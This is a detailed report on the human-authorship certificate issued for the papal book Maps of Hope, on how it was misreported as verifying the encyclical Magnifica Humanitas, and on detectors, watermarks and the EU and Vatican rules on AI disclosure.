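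The date of the verification is uncertain too. The university wrote in early August that the company had verified the book "last month", meaning July. But a search index holds a copy of Australian Catholic University's *Read the ACU-produced book, Maps of Hope* dated 19 June that already shows the ProudlyHuman mark and a QR code. This isn't conclusive, because indexes sometimes refresh a page's text and keep an older date. If the June date is right, the company certified the book within about three weeks of its launch on 28 May and waited at least a month to announce it. On 21 July the company said only that it was announcing the verification that day, which leaves open when it completed it. The university may have dated the verification from the announcement.

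If the certificate was issued in June, it came during the dispute over the encyclical, but that would not show that the dispute prompted it. Nobody has said when Finkel first approached Skrbis. The company had also spent April accumulating firsts, so it had an obvious reason to want to certify a book by the pope even without the dispute.

### Why they wanted a certificate

Finkel's main argument, which he made at the August launch, is that consumers have a "fundamental right" to know whether an AI or a person created the music, book or video they are about to consume. He said they can't make an informed choice unless someone labels it, and that all responsible creators should be willing to prove that a human made their work. The Next Web reports that he sees labels as filling a gap, since no law requires writers to disclose their use of AI.

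That last demand would put the burden of proof on people who have given no reason for suspicion. Maeve Heaney, a theologian on the same panel, agreed that declaring human authorship was good practice but was more relaxed about AI itself. She said students and teachers can't avoid AI completely, so they should be honest about when and how they use it.

In another example, quoted by GMX, Finkel described people in a church who expect a sermon to contain the genuine religious wisdom of the priest delivering it. The example fits his certificate badly, because a sermon written by the priest's colleague would be human-authored and deserve the label without containing the priest's own wisdom. Popes have long had help with their speeches, so the certificate could assure Leo's listeners that a chatbot didn't write his words, but not that he wrote them himself.

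Skrbis gave two reasons for the certificate. In the announcement, he said it was valuable to be able to say confidently that a work came from human reflection and judgement, and he linked this to a line in *Magnifica Humanitas* about teaching people to decide when not to use AI. He told the Daily Telegraph that the certificate was a way of testing the difficult environment that universities now work in. Both reasons concern the example the university wanted to set and don't imply that he had doubts about the book.

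### The procedure

An application begins with a form and an identity check. BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* (2026), an unsigned article that largely repeats the company's own description, says the company matches the applicant to the credited author. This is simple for a novelist who uploads a manuscript, but a volume with papal texts, a cardinal's foreword and three academics' contributions may credit people who didn't write the sentences themselves.

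The authors or their representatives then sign a declaration which, according to GMX, confirms that they did not use AI to produce first drafts, sentences or paragraphs. Schwartz found a list of permitted uses on the company's website, including research, spelling and grammar checks, and "editorial prompting". BriefGlance's list adds transcription and early brainstorming, and it says the company forbids using AI to rewrite sentences as well as to generate them. Finkel calls this a *de minimis* standard, a legal term for amounts too small to matter. He told Schwartz that it came from the US Copyright Office, which will not grant copyright in AI-generated text.

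Editing is hard to separate from rewriting in practice. The rules appear to allow a speechwriter to ask a chatbot which paragraphs of a homily drag and then fix them by hand, but they forbid pasting in the chatbot's improved version of one sentence. The two homilies might differ by a dozen words. Translation is another problem, because neither list mentions it. The certified book is in English, and Leo gives many of his addresses in Italian, so translators presumably wrote much of the wording that the company tested.

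After the declaration, the company runs the text through AI detectors. GMX quotes Finkel telling an interviewer that the company uses "a suite of four or five of them and our own averaging algorithm". He said the company tests the suite every night to make sure it still works. *Maps of Hope* came out as "basically purely human", and the company certified it within a day of assessing it.

Software can easily read a short book in a day, but that is very little time to find out how a dozen or so texts were written, several of them in Vatican offices on the other side of the world. None of the accounts mentions interviewing drafters or inspecting drafts and notes, though at least one rival scheme requires an interview. The check appears to have consisted of signed declarations and a software analysis, although the company may have gathered the declarations earlier.

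Authors whose work fails can appeal. The certificate lasts for the lifetime of the work, according to BriefGlance, and the company may later check that nobody has used AI to significantly change a digital edition. It can withdraw a certificate if the authors' claims prove false.

The threat of losing the certificate is some deterrent for most authors, since an editor, a co-writer or a former assistant might talk. Vatican drafting is much more secret, so the company would have little chance of finding out if an aide had used a chatbot for a 2025 homily.

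Reports of the certificate's price differ. Schwartz reported a fee of $99 in February, and BriefGlance reported US$10 for a first book in April. The company may have changed its prices or introduced a lower price for first applications. Neither the company nor the university has said whether the university paid anything.

### What the company keeps to itself

Finkel told Schwartz that the company doesn't disclose how its system works, because people would then try to game it. The company's announcement and the interviews don't name the detectors or explain how the algorithm weighs them. They also don't give the scores for *Maps of Hope* or the score a book needs to pass.

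Some of this secrecy is defensible. Indicator's reporter got most machine-written samples past Pangram, and applicants could do the same if they knew which programs they had to beat. That is a reason to withhold the programs' names and weights. But publishing the average score for each text in a finished book would help a cheat very little, and it would let readers see whether "basically" meant 99.9% or 91%.

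Without those details, the evidence for the system's accuracy comes from the company itself. Finkel and Woods told Schwartz that they were confident of getting the answer right 99% of the time. A system can be that accurate overall and still miss many of the books written with AI. If 1,000 people apply and only 20 of them used AI to write their books, a system that passes the 980 honest applicants and 10 of the 20 dishonest ones is still right 99% of the time.

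Finkel also described a challenge from a well-known philosopher, who submitted two texts on the same topic. The philosopher had written one, and Claude had written the other after long coaching in the philosopher's style. The company identified the imitation. This was a harder test than a plain chatbot essay, but it involved only one pair, and a random guess would be right half the time.

The nightly tests are more reassuring in principle, because companies update their detectors often and a nightly run could catch a sudden loss of accuracy. Their usefulness depends on the test texts, which the company hasn't described. If those are mostly novels and blog posts, the tests provide little evidence of the detector's accuracy on homilies.

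Because the digital edition of *Maps of Hope* is free, anyone with a detector subscription could fill part of the gap by running its ten papal texts through the detector one at a time and publishing the results.

### How far a pass should lower suspicion

The value of a pass depends on how often the detectors miss AI writing and how likely AI writing was in the first place. The company hasn't published its error rates, so the figures that follow are illustrative.

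Suppose that aides used AI beyond the permitted limits on 100 of 1,000 speeches. The detectors miss 30% of these AI-assisted speeches and correctly pass all 900 human ones, so 930 speeches pass, 30 of them AI-assisted. The chance that a certified speech is AI-assisted is therefore 30 in 930, or about 3%, compared with 10% before the test.

The general formula is:

P(AI-assisted, given a pass) = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

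Here p is the suspicion before the test, m is the share of AI-assisted texts that the detectors miss, and f is the share of human texts that they wrongly fail. With f at zero, it gives these results:

| Suspicion before the test | After a pass, if detectors miss 2% | If they miss 30% | If they miss 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 2% | 23% | 44% |

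Published tests suggest which column fits each kind of chatbot use. Good detectors miss only about 2% of the text that a chatbot writes from a simple request, so a pass is strong evidence that no aide asked a chatbot for a whole speech and handed it to the pope unchanged. The 30% column is closer to Pangram's miss rate in tests where a language model had reworded a person's draft. If an aide let a chatbot polish only a few sentences, the miss rate could easily be above 30%.

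The first row describes someone who, like Finkel, was nearly certain of the result beforehand. For that reader the certificate changes almost nothing.

In one respect, a pass for this book should count for more than a "human" label on the encyclical. In the introduction, Skrbis dates the texts to the first months of Leo XIV's pontificate, which began in May 2025. An aide who used a chatbot for them would have used a model from that period, and detector makers had plenty of time to train on its output before June or July 2026. The encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared just after Pangram had admitted missing some text from the newest models.

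Appeals and averaging also raise the miss rate. An AI-assisted text that fails at first may pass on appeal. Averaging makes false accusations rarer because a single high score is less likely to fail a text, but this is true even when that score is right. The five scores for the Authors Guild's 2020 news item ranged from 0% to 96% AI and average 23%, so averaging would have protected the writer from the one detector that was badly wrong. But if an aide has had a paragraph reworded, and one of four detectors correctly scores it at 90% while the others give it 10%, the average is 30% and the paragraph probably passes.

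The declaration makes up for less of this than it should. A novelist who had used a chatbot would have to lie to sign it, and many would rather not apply. Here, though, the company made the offer, so the decision to apply is weaker evidence of human authorship than usual. Anyone who signed on Leo's behalf could also have been entirely honest without knowing what a speechwriter did in October 2025. The declaration is most useful for the foreword, the introduction and the two essays, whose writers could vouch for their own work. It adds little for the papal texts unless the signer checked with the people who drafted them before signing.

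### One score for a whole book

The calculation above is for a single speech, but *Maps of Hope* has ten papal texts, and readers may want to know whether AI was used in any of them. If each text had a separate 10% chance of being AI-assisted beforehand, the chance that at least one was would be 65%. If all ten then passed separately, lowering the chance to 3.2% each, the chance for at least one would still be 28%. The true figures are probably lower, because the same few people may have worked on several of the texts, and if they avoided AI for one they probably avoided it for the others. Even so, a reader can be fairly sure that any one speech was written without AI, but noticeably less sure that all ten were.

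Those figures also hold only if the company scored each text separately, which Finkel's remarks leave unclear. He told his interviewer that the collection as a whole was "basically purely human". At the launch in August he said that the pope's speeches, the cardinal's foreword, the vice-chancellor's introduction and the two academic contributions had all tested as clearly human-authored. This suggests that each contributor received a separate result, but Finkel still grouped the speeches together.

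The difference matters because a few AI passages hardly change the average for a whole book. The shortest papal texts in *Maps of Hope* take up about four pages each, in a book with roughly 130 pages of text. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that a chatbot had written one four-page address and people had written everything else. A perfect detector would classify about 3% of the book as AI-written. It would be fair to call the book "basically purely human" even though a chatbot had written one entire address.

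*Magnifica Humanitas* is a real example, since Pangram rated it 94% human overall despite flagging eight segments. The encyclical would easily pass the 25% threshold that researchers have used for the book market. Proudly Human's threshold could be far stricter, but the company hasn't published it, so nobody can tell whether the encyclical would have earned the same mark as the speeches.

The company's declaration rules out even one AI-written sentence, but Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors on the market, can't reliably identify AI-written passages shorter than about 75 words. Averaging several detectors over a long text is unlikely to do better. For individual sentences, the certificate therefore depends entirely on the signer's word.

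In April, Pangram's browser extension flagged some of the posts on Leo's X account. It is not known whether any of them quotes a text in *Maps of Hope*. If one does, Pangram has flagged the same words in a short post and passed them as part of a book. The most likely explanation would be that the post was too short for Pangram to classify reliably, but the book's average score could also have hidden the passage. Scoring the full speech quoted in the post on its own would help to decide between the two.

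## July and August 2026: how the certificate was reported as proof about the encyclical

Proudly Human published its release at 5:51 a.m. New York time on 21 July. Less than 21 hours later, the French technology site Clubic published an article whose headline said the Vatican had used an AI detector to prove the encyclical authentic. In the article itself, *Le Vatican utilise un détecteur d’IA pour prouver que l’encyclique anti-IA*, Loupia (2026) was less definite, reporting that the company had certified the pope's speeches, which then served as a reference for checking *Magnifica Humanitas*. The headline closely resembles that of Dellinger's Gizmodo article, so the two may not be independent.

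The Polish technology site Spider's Web went further, reporting in *Certyfikat "człowieczeństwa" dla papieża. Zaskakująca reakcja na internetowe plotki* that the Vatican had submitted the encyclical itself and obtained a certificate for it, and that *Maps of Hope* had passed a similar check. WWWhat's New, a Spanish-language site, reported that the Vatican had hired the company for that purpose. The Romanian news agency Mediafax identified the right book in *Papa Leon al XIV-lea a vrut să demonstreze că discursurile sale nu*, but its headline was that the pope wanted to show that AI had not written his speeches.

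| Date | Outlet | Text certified, by this account | Who asked, by this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Proudly Human (release) | *Maps of Hope* | Not stated |
| 21 July | CathNews | *Maps of Hope* | The company approached the university |
| 22 July | Loupia (Clubic) | The speeches in the article, the encyclical in the headline | The Vatican |
| July | Spider's Web | The encyclical, and also *Maps of Hope* | The Vatican |
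| After the release | The Next Web | *Maps of Hope* | The pope's "camp" |
| After the release | Mediafax | *Maps of Hope* | The publisher |
| After the release | WWWhat's New | The encyclical | The Vatican, which hired the company |

### Which text the company tested

The company and the university agree on this. Proudly Human named *Maps of Hope* in the first sentence of its release. On its web page for the book, Australian Catholic University states that the company has certified *Maps of Hope* and does not mention the encyclical. At the Australian launch in August, Finkel listed only the contents of the book as having passed.

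In its article about that launch, Australian Catholic University twice called *Maps of Hope* the first publication with remarks by a global religious leader that the company had verified. That claim would be false if the company had already certified the encyclical. It would still be true if the encyclical's certificate came later, but the company would then have had to issue it within ten days of the launch, because Spider's Web was already reporting one in July.

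Clubic's claim about a reference text is harder to rule out, because the company could have compared the two texts without issuing a second certificate. According to Spider's Web, Vatican representatives gave the company Leo's earlier speeches and writings so that it could check whether the encyclical matched them in style, vocabulary and sentence construction.

But Finkel has never described such a step in the interviews and announcements about the certificate, and the detectors his company uses need only the text being tested.

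Comparing *Magnifica Humanitas* with Leo's speeches would also not prove whether people or a machine wrote it. Such comparisons can help to show whether the same person wrote two texts. But if Vatican officials drafted much of the encyclical, it could differ from Leo's speeches without any AI being involved, and a chatbot given a few of his speeches to imitate might match them well.

Spider's Web and Mediafax both credit The Guardian, but their accounts differ. Mediafax says the company checked only *Maps of Hope*. At least one of the two must have altered the newspaper's report, so the credit in Spider's Web is not evidence that The Guardian made the mistake.

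The Polish article in Spider's Web seems to have taken a real description of the check on *Maps of Hope* and applied it to the encyclical. The steps it describes also appear in GMX's report on *Maps of Hope*, except for the stylistic comparison, which must have come from somewhere else.

### Who asked for the check

The release does not settle this question. The evidence that Finkel made the offer comes from the Daily Telegraph article that CathNews summarised. The newspaper probably did its own interviews, since the release lacks this detail and some of the article's quotations, and did not go out until 7:51 pm in Melbourne.

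In August Finkel thanked the university, not the Vatican, which fits that account. Mediafax's statement that the company acted at the publisher's request also fits, because the university could have accepted Finkel's offer and then filed the application. Mediafax seems not to have realised that the university was the publisher, since it lists the two separately.

The Next Web identified the book correctly but reported that the pope's camp had turned to AI to defend him from the claims about his encyclical. "Camp" could loosely include a Catholic university in Australia, but the motive is a larger problem because neither Finkel nor Skrbis has said the aim was to defend the pope. Skrbis came closest in August, when he said that discussion of the book and the encyclical had highlighted the importance of his university's values. He may have had the claims in mind, but he was talking about educating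 the whole person.

There is little evidence of Vatican involvement. Mediafax, like GMX, mentions Vatican representatives in connection with the certificate. Vatican representatives did attend the book's launch in Rome in May, as Australian Catholic University reported in *ACU launches landmark book exploring Pope Leo XIV’s reflections on education*. The phrase may have come from stories about the launch, but that is a guess.

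Even if the Dicastery for Culture and Education helped with the forms, it was not among the three Vatican offices that were to review the encyclical, according to the Italian report from January. Its staff could therefore vouch for the speeches without knowing how *Magnifica Humanitas* was drafted.

The best-supported account is therefore that an Australian company offered the check and an Australian university accepted. There is no good evidence that the Vatican commissioned it, and none of the more detailed accounts mentions the Vatican paying for it.

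### Is there a separate certificate for the encyclical?

Under the company's rules, only authors or their representatives can apply, so an application for the encyclical would have had to come from the pope or someone acting for him. If the encyclical has a certificate under those rules, the university could not have obtained it without the Vatican's authorisation.

The company could still have run the encyclical through its detectors privately, since the text is free online. That would have produced a score but not a certificate, because nobody would have signed the declaration. The company has not announced a score for the encyclical.

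The company's release, the university's pages about the book, and the reports by CathNews, The Next Web, GMX and Mediafax contain no sign of a certificate for the encyclical and no Holy See statement about one. The Holy See Press Office's bulletin, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), records the signing and the launch, but it dates from 25 May, eight weeks before the company's announcement.

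The sources consulted contain no evidence of a certificate, but this does not prove that none exists. These sources would not include a certificate listed only on the company's own website or a Vatican statement published only in Italian.

How much the silence counts depends on how likely the company would have been to publicise a certificate. Suppose that a reader of the Polish article starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the company certified the encyclical, and that it would have announced this nine times out of ten. After finding no announcement, the reader should lower the chance to about 1%:

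(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

If there was only a 50% chance that the company would have announced the certificate, because the Vatican might have insisted on secrecy, the result is about 5%. These starting figures are invented, but the company did have a strong reason to announce it. The company had been publicising one first after another, and a certificate for the pope's encyclical on AI, during a public argument about whether AI had written it, would have been worth far more to the company than one for a free collection of speeches.

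According to Spider's Web, Zhang had told Snopes that nobody could settle the question without confirmation or an explanation from the Vatican. An official certificate would have been the first such response, so people following the argument would also have noticed it. But The Next Web's article about the company's announcement mentions no Vatican answer to the accusation, only that the Vatican never confirmed it.

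### Why the two texts were easy to confuse

Two papal texts on AI came out that week in May, but only the encyclical was famous and faced an open accusation, from Linch Zhang. When a company announced two months later that people had written the pope's words, it was natural to take this as a reply to the accusation. That also made a better story, because few readers in France or Poland would have heard of a book from an Australian university, while many had heard that a chatbot might have written the encyclical.

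The wording of the release made the mistake easier to make. The headline referred only to "Pope Leo XIV's writings", which could include the encyclical, and the dateline listed both Rome and Melbourne. In the second paragraph, the company went straight from the book to the encyclical and then praised the Vatican for "shedding light on the matter". The company was referring to whether people are using AI for good, but a hurried reader could think the Vatican had cleared up who wrote the encyclical.

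The quotations were even more misleading for journalists. Finkel and Skrbis both named the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, but neither mentioned *Maps of Hope*, the book that the company had certified.

Even accurate reports could give the impression that the certificate covered the encyclical. CathNews illustrated its story with the cover of *Magnifica Humanitas* and opened by saying that the pope's "writings on artificial intelligence" had been verified. It did not name the book, *Maps of Hope*, until the next paragraph. GMX introduced *Maps of Hope* as a collection published alongside the encyclical, then began the next sentence with "In the document", without making clear which one it meant.

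None of this fully excuses the errors, since the company had named the book in its first sentence and CathNews had reported on the same day who approached whom. Spider's Web covered the accusation carefully, reporting that Zhang suspected officials more than the pope and including Pangram's result for the whole encyclical. Its readers would have understood the suspicion but wrongly believed that the Vatican had answered it.

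The university could have corrected the record in August, when it published its article about the Australian launch. Clubic's headline had by then been online for more than a week. The article identifies the certified book correctly but does not mention the mistaken reports. The university was not responsible for other people's headlines, but it could easily have added a sentence stating that the certificate did not cover the encyclical.

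## Other ways to show that people wrote a text, and the rules on disclosure

In October 2026, Swiss church leaders, including the Catholic bishops, issued joint guidelines on AI. The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders’ AI guidelines* reports that several detectors indicated significant AI involvement in the text. The case closely resembles the dispute over *Magnifica Humanitas*, except that the bishops' conference answered when The Pillar asked about it.

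Its spokesperson said that AI tools had helped with the early research, mainly by analysing existing church and secular statements on AI. A working group from the different churches then "substantially revised" what she called the original framework. A wider consultation on the full draft drew more than 200 comments. The churches used AI again in the final edit, to make the language consistent and refine the wording, and for the translations. She said that people made the theological judgements and remained responsible for the text.

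A detector couldn't have provided that account, because it can't show at which stage a chatbot changed the wording. The account is also fairly credible, since the churches had little to gain by falsely admitting to AI use. But the spokesperson did not say who wrote the original framework, so a chatbot may have produced the first outline. The Pillar quoted from an English working translation, and if it ran the detectors on that version, the translation software could account for some of the result.

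### Testimony and signed declarations

Testimony works best when the witness knows what everyone did. The Swiss churches seem to have agreed on their use of AI, so one person could describe it. For the encyclical, a witness would have to know what the drafters, the reviewers in three Vatican offices, and the translators did. Christopher Hale's statement that people wrote the first drafts with pens, even if true, covers only the drafters.

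Denials from only some of a text's drafters are weaker evidence than they seem. To use invented numbers, if 20 people worked on an encyclical and each had an independent 3% chance of having used a chatbot, the chance that at least one of them did is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If ten of them truthfully say that they didn't, the chance is still 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, because the other ten have said nothing. A denial from one well-placed drafter therefore would not settle much, but an admission such as "I used Claude for chapter one" can settle the matter for that chapter.

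In a signed declaration, the signer accepts a definition of human authorship and testifies that the work meets it, with a penalty for a false statement. The declaration can still be false if the signer lies or doesn't know what a colleague did. For a team-written text, it would be better for each drafter, editor and translator to sign for their own part. The Vatican could then publish only the declaration's wording and the number of signers, and keep the names private.

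### Other certificates

The best-known certificate based on a declaration is Human Authored, a registered mark owned by the Authors Guild in the United States. The Guild requires authors to attest that a book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. Its *Human Authored Certification* lists spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming and research as acceptable uses of AI. Proudly Human sets similar limits but also runs detectors on the text.

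Authors Guild members have their identity checked when they join, and other authors go through an outside verification service. For each title, the author signs a licence agreement guaranteeing that the book is human-authored, and the Guild then issues the mark and a registration number. The Guild doesn't list a test of the text among these steps, so a dishonest author could easily get the mark, although a false guarantee would break the licence.

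The Authors Guild's Human Authored certification scheme began in January 2025 for members only. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) describes a public database where authors or publishers register books, so readers can check that a mark is real. Somers's *Authors Guild Officially Launches Human Authored Certification Program* (2026) reported that the scheme opened to the public on 3 March 2026, at $10 a book for non-members and free for members. Publishers can buy certificates in batches, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

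AI CERTs, a company that sells qualifications in AI, reports that 3,000 members certified 5,000 titles during the trial period. These figures are second-hand and don't include books certified since the public launch.

Britain has at least two similar marks. The Society of Authors, a writers' union, launched a logo at the London Book Fair in March 2026, and a firm, Books By People, offers a stamp for "Organic Literature". AI CERTs' *Why Content Authenticity Standards Matter for Human-Written Books* mentions the stamp but doesn't give its rules or the number of books that carry it. Unless a firm publishes its rules, readers can't know whether its stamp forbids text that a chatbot has reworded or only text that a chatbot first drafted.

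None of these marks suits an encyclical well. The Guild's covers only books published in the United States, and Leo would have to guarantee the whole text himself or authorise someone to do so. Whoever signed would be vouching for sentences that drafters and translators wrote. The declaration for *Maps of Hope* has the same weakness.

### Drafts and version histories

Dated drafts are stronger evidence than a signature because they show the text changing. Many word processors save a timestamped record of edits. When someone composes a paragraph at the keyboard, the record usually shows uneven progress, with deletions and revisions, while text from a chatbot is often pasted in all at once.

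The record is easy to fake, though, because anyone can read a chatbot's answer in one window and type it into another. Handwritten pages can be faked the same way. Honest writers can also look guilty if they compose in one program and paste the result into another. When one office emails a file to another, the copy may not include its history.

Drafts of a team-written and translated text are useful mainly because they could show when a phrase was added and in which language. If the striking phrases in the paragraphs on Babel and Nehemiah, which Pangram flagged most strongly, were already in an early Italian draft, the English translators didn't introduce them. If the phrases first appeared in a late revision, investigators would know which office to ask. They could also run a detector on each draft and see where the score jumped.

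The Vatican could answer most of the question by publishing only the successive drafts of the eight segments that Pangram flagged. An outside historian could also read the drafts in private and report the findings, which would protect the drafters' names.

The Vatican has kept this kind of material before. Alejandro Mario Dieguez could follow Pius XII's encyclicals through several sets of proofs because the papers survived. But historians did not get access to them until 2020, more than 60 years after Pius's death.

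### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (August 2026) mentioned in passing that Claude was now adding one to its text.

In a common watermarking design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before choosing each word, then nudges the model towards one half. The split changes from word to word, so readers don't notice it. A human writer doesn't know the key and picks from the favoured half about 50% of the time.

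To check a passage of n words, someone with the key counts the words from the favoured half, g, and calculates how far the count is from chance:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

In a 200-word passage, a human writer would pick about 100 favoured words. A count of 130 gives a z of about 4.2, and fewer than one human passage in 50,000 would score that high. Anthropic's method may differ in its details.

Watermarking has an advantage over a detector such as Pangram, which may misclassify kinds of writing that were rare in its training data. A watermark's favoured words depend on the key, not on style, so a solemn human writer is no more likely to match the pattern than a chatty one.

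Editing weakens the pattern. If a person replaced half the words in that passage, the expected count would fall from 130 to about 115, which roughly one human passage in 50 would reach by chance. Translation removes the pattern almost entirely, because every word changes. For a translated text, that weakness is also useful. Assuming that the Italian came first, a watermark could separate drafting from translation:

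| How people used the chatbot | Watermark in the Italian | Watermark in the English |
|---|---|---|
| It drafted the Italian, and people translated it | Yes | No |
| People wrote the Italian, and it translated the text | No | Yes |
| It did both | Yes | Yes |
| It suggested changes, and people made them in their own words | Little or none | None |

A positive result would therefore be very informative, but a negative one proves little, because the writer may have used a model without a watermark or reworded its answer. *Magnifica Humanitas* may also be too early to carry a watermark. It came out in May, and the law that requires AI companies to mark their output took effect only in August. If Anthropic introduced its watermark after May, the absence of one in the encyclical would not help show whether the drafters used Claude.

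### The EU's disclosure law

That law, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, requires companies that provide AI systems to make their output detectable by machine. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) notes an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. Light polishing, one of the likelier explanations for the traces in the encyclical, might therefore go unmarked. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

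Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, have a separate duty to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). An amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Lumenova AI (2026) explains that the delay doesn't cover the rule on public-interest text.

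An encyclical on AI would probably count as such a text. The European Commission includes opinions as well as facts in "informing the public", and its list of public-interest matters covers politics, fundamental rights, and economic and scientific developments open to public debate. Leo addressed his encyclical to all people of goodwill and discussed nearly all of these subjects.

Being outside the EU would not by itself exempt the Vatican. The duty covers organisations elsewhere if they foresee that people in the EU will use the AI system's output. The Vatican publishes its encyclicals online in Italian, French, German and other EU languages, so it would be hard to argue that it did not foresee readers there. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Even if the duty applied, EU countries might not try to fine the Holy See,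 which is the pope's government of the worldwide Church and a sovereign body in international law.

The Act wouldn't have required a label on *Magnifica Humanitas* or *Maps of Hope* in any case, if only because texts published before 2 August 2026 don't need one.

The more important reason is an exception that would also cover most future encyclicals. A publisher need not disclose AI text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, people who know the subject must examine the substance and check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. An encyclical that theologians have drafted, three Vatican offices have reviewed and the pope has signed would easily meet this standard, even if a chatbot wrote whole paragraphs of it. One of the guidelines'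 examples is an AI-supported translation of a human-written article that a person has reviewed.

The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editors have signed off, which matters for a text that many people work on. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May and the Vatican published it ten days later. If the law had been in force and a translator had reworked the English with a chatbot in those ten days, with nobody checking the result, the translation could have required a label. The Swiss churches used AI in their final edit, so whether the exception covered a text like theirs would depend on whether the editors signed off before or after that edit.

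The Latin edition could test the labelling rule. In June its translators did not expect to finish before the end of the summer, and a text that AI produced before 2 August still needs a label if it is published after that date. If the translators used AI, a careful reading by the Vatican's Latinists would satisfy the exception.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Still, the law clearly differs from a human-authorship certificate because it mainly concerns who is responsible for a text rather than how the text was written. Von Nell-Breuning drafted *Quadragesimo anno*, but the encyclical was Pius XI's because he issued it. The EU's exception treats a chatbot's draft in much the same way.

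### The Vatican's own rules

Vatican City State adopted AI guidelines in December 2024, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Their labelling rules are stricter than EU law. Article 7 of the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) requires texts, music, photographs and other works made with AI to carry the letters "IA", for *intelligenza artificiale*. It has no exception for human review and sets no minimum amount of AI use.

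The guidelines would require the label on a museum catalogue written with a chatbot, but they almost certainly don't apply to an encyclical. They bind the Governorate, the civil administration of Vatican City, along with its scientific and operational bodies, its staff and contractors, and the city state's courts. The offices that reviewed *Magnifica Humanitas* belong to the Holy See, which is a separate institution.

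The guidelines also came into force before the laws and regulations for carrying them out had been issued, according to Vatican City State's *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, published about two weeks later. A five-member commission was to draft those laws and regulations and report every six months on the effects of AI in the state.

The Holy See now has its own commission on AI. Czerny (2026) announced in *Rescriptum ex Audientia SS.mi circa l’istituzione della Commissione Interdicasteriale sull’Intelligenza Artificiale* that Leo had approved it on 3 May, and the Vatican published the notice on 16 May, the day after Leo signed the encyclical. Seven Vatican bodies send representatives and are to share information about their work on AI, including policies for its use inside the Holy See. The notice is the closest thing to a rule on AI in papal drafting, but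 it sets out no policy and requires no disclosure.

The commission's members include Czerny's and Fernández's offices and the department that collaborated on *Maps of Hope*, but not the Secretariat of State, which was to review the encyclical last and has often handled the final stages of papal documents. Any policy the members agreed among themselves might therefore not cover one of the offices most likely to make late changes to an encyclical.

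RIIAL's *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* reports that Czerny told AI researchers at a meeting on 30 October that the commission was especially interested in moving from words and ideas to possible policies and concrete action. He was talking about AI in society, not promising rules for the Vatican's own writers.

The notice that set up the commission also ends by stating that its original language is Italian. An official told reporters that the encyclical had no original version. Stating the original language of each of the encyclical's chapters would be a small disclosure, and it would make any later test of the text much easier to interpret.

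### What the encyclical says about transparency

In paragraph 100 of the encyclical, Leo XIV discusses people who turn to chatbots for advice, friendship or love. He writes that when words are simulated, "they do not build genuine relationships, but only their appearance", though he also says such imitation can sometimes help. Critics who accused the Vatican of hypocrisy could quote that line on its own against any pope who sent the faithful a chatbot's prose, but Leo doesn't discuss using AI to draft a document that a person then reads, corrects and signs.

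Leo XIV's remarks on restraint are also narrow in scope. Paragraph 140, which Zlatko Skrbis cited when explaining the certificate, is about education. In it, he worries that quick answers and summaries will take away people's desire to ask questions. An official who had a chatbot summarise 135 years of Catholic social teaching would ignore the spirit of that advice but wouldn't break any rule in it.

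The passages on accountability are more relevant. In paragraph 105, Leo XIV asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design AI systems to those who rely on them for decisions. Someone must be able to explain a decision and put right any harm. In paragraph 164 he applies this to credit, hiring and access to services, where he wants people to be able to understand and contest decisions. A papal signature meets part of this standard because everyone knows who answers for an encyclical, but it doesn't help a reader find out how a doubtful sentence got there.

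The best argument for disclosure is what Leo XIV asks of the Church in the encyclical. In paragraph 86, he says the Church must apply its social teaching to its own structures, and he cites a recent synod's call for a culture of transparency, accountability and evaluation. In paragraph 138, he asks Christian communities to commit to transparency in communication. He adds that the Church "must not wait for others to compel us" to face uncomfortable truths.

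That last phrase refers to abuse and other injustices that journalists had exposed. These are far more serious than the undisclosed use of a chatbot, so it would be unfair to treat silence about drafting as the same kind of failure. Still, the general principle in paragraph 138 isn't limited to scandals, and the Vatican could easily follow it with a short note, like the Swiss churches' answer, saying whether anyone had used AI and for which tasks, without naming any drafters.
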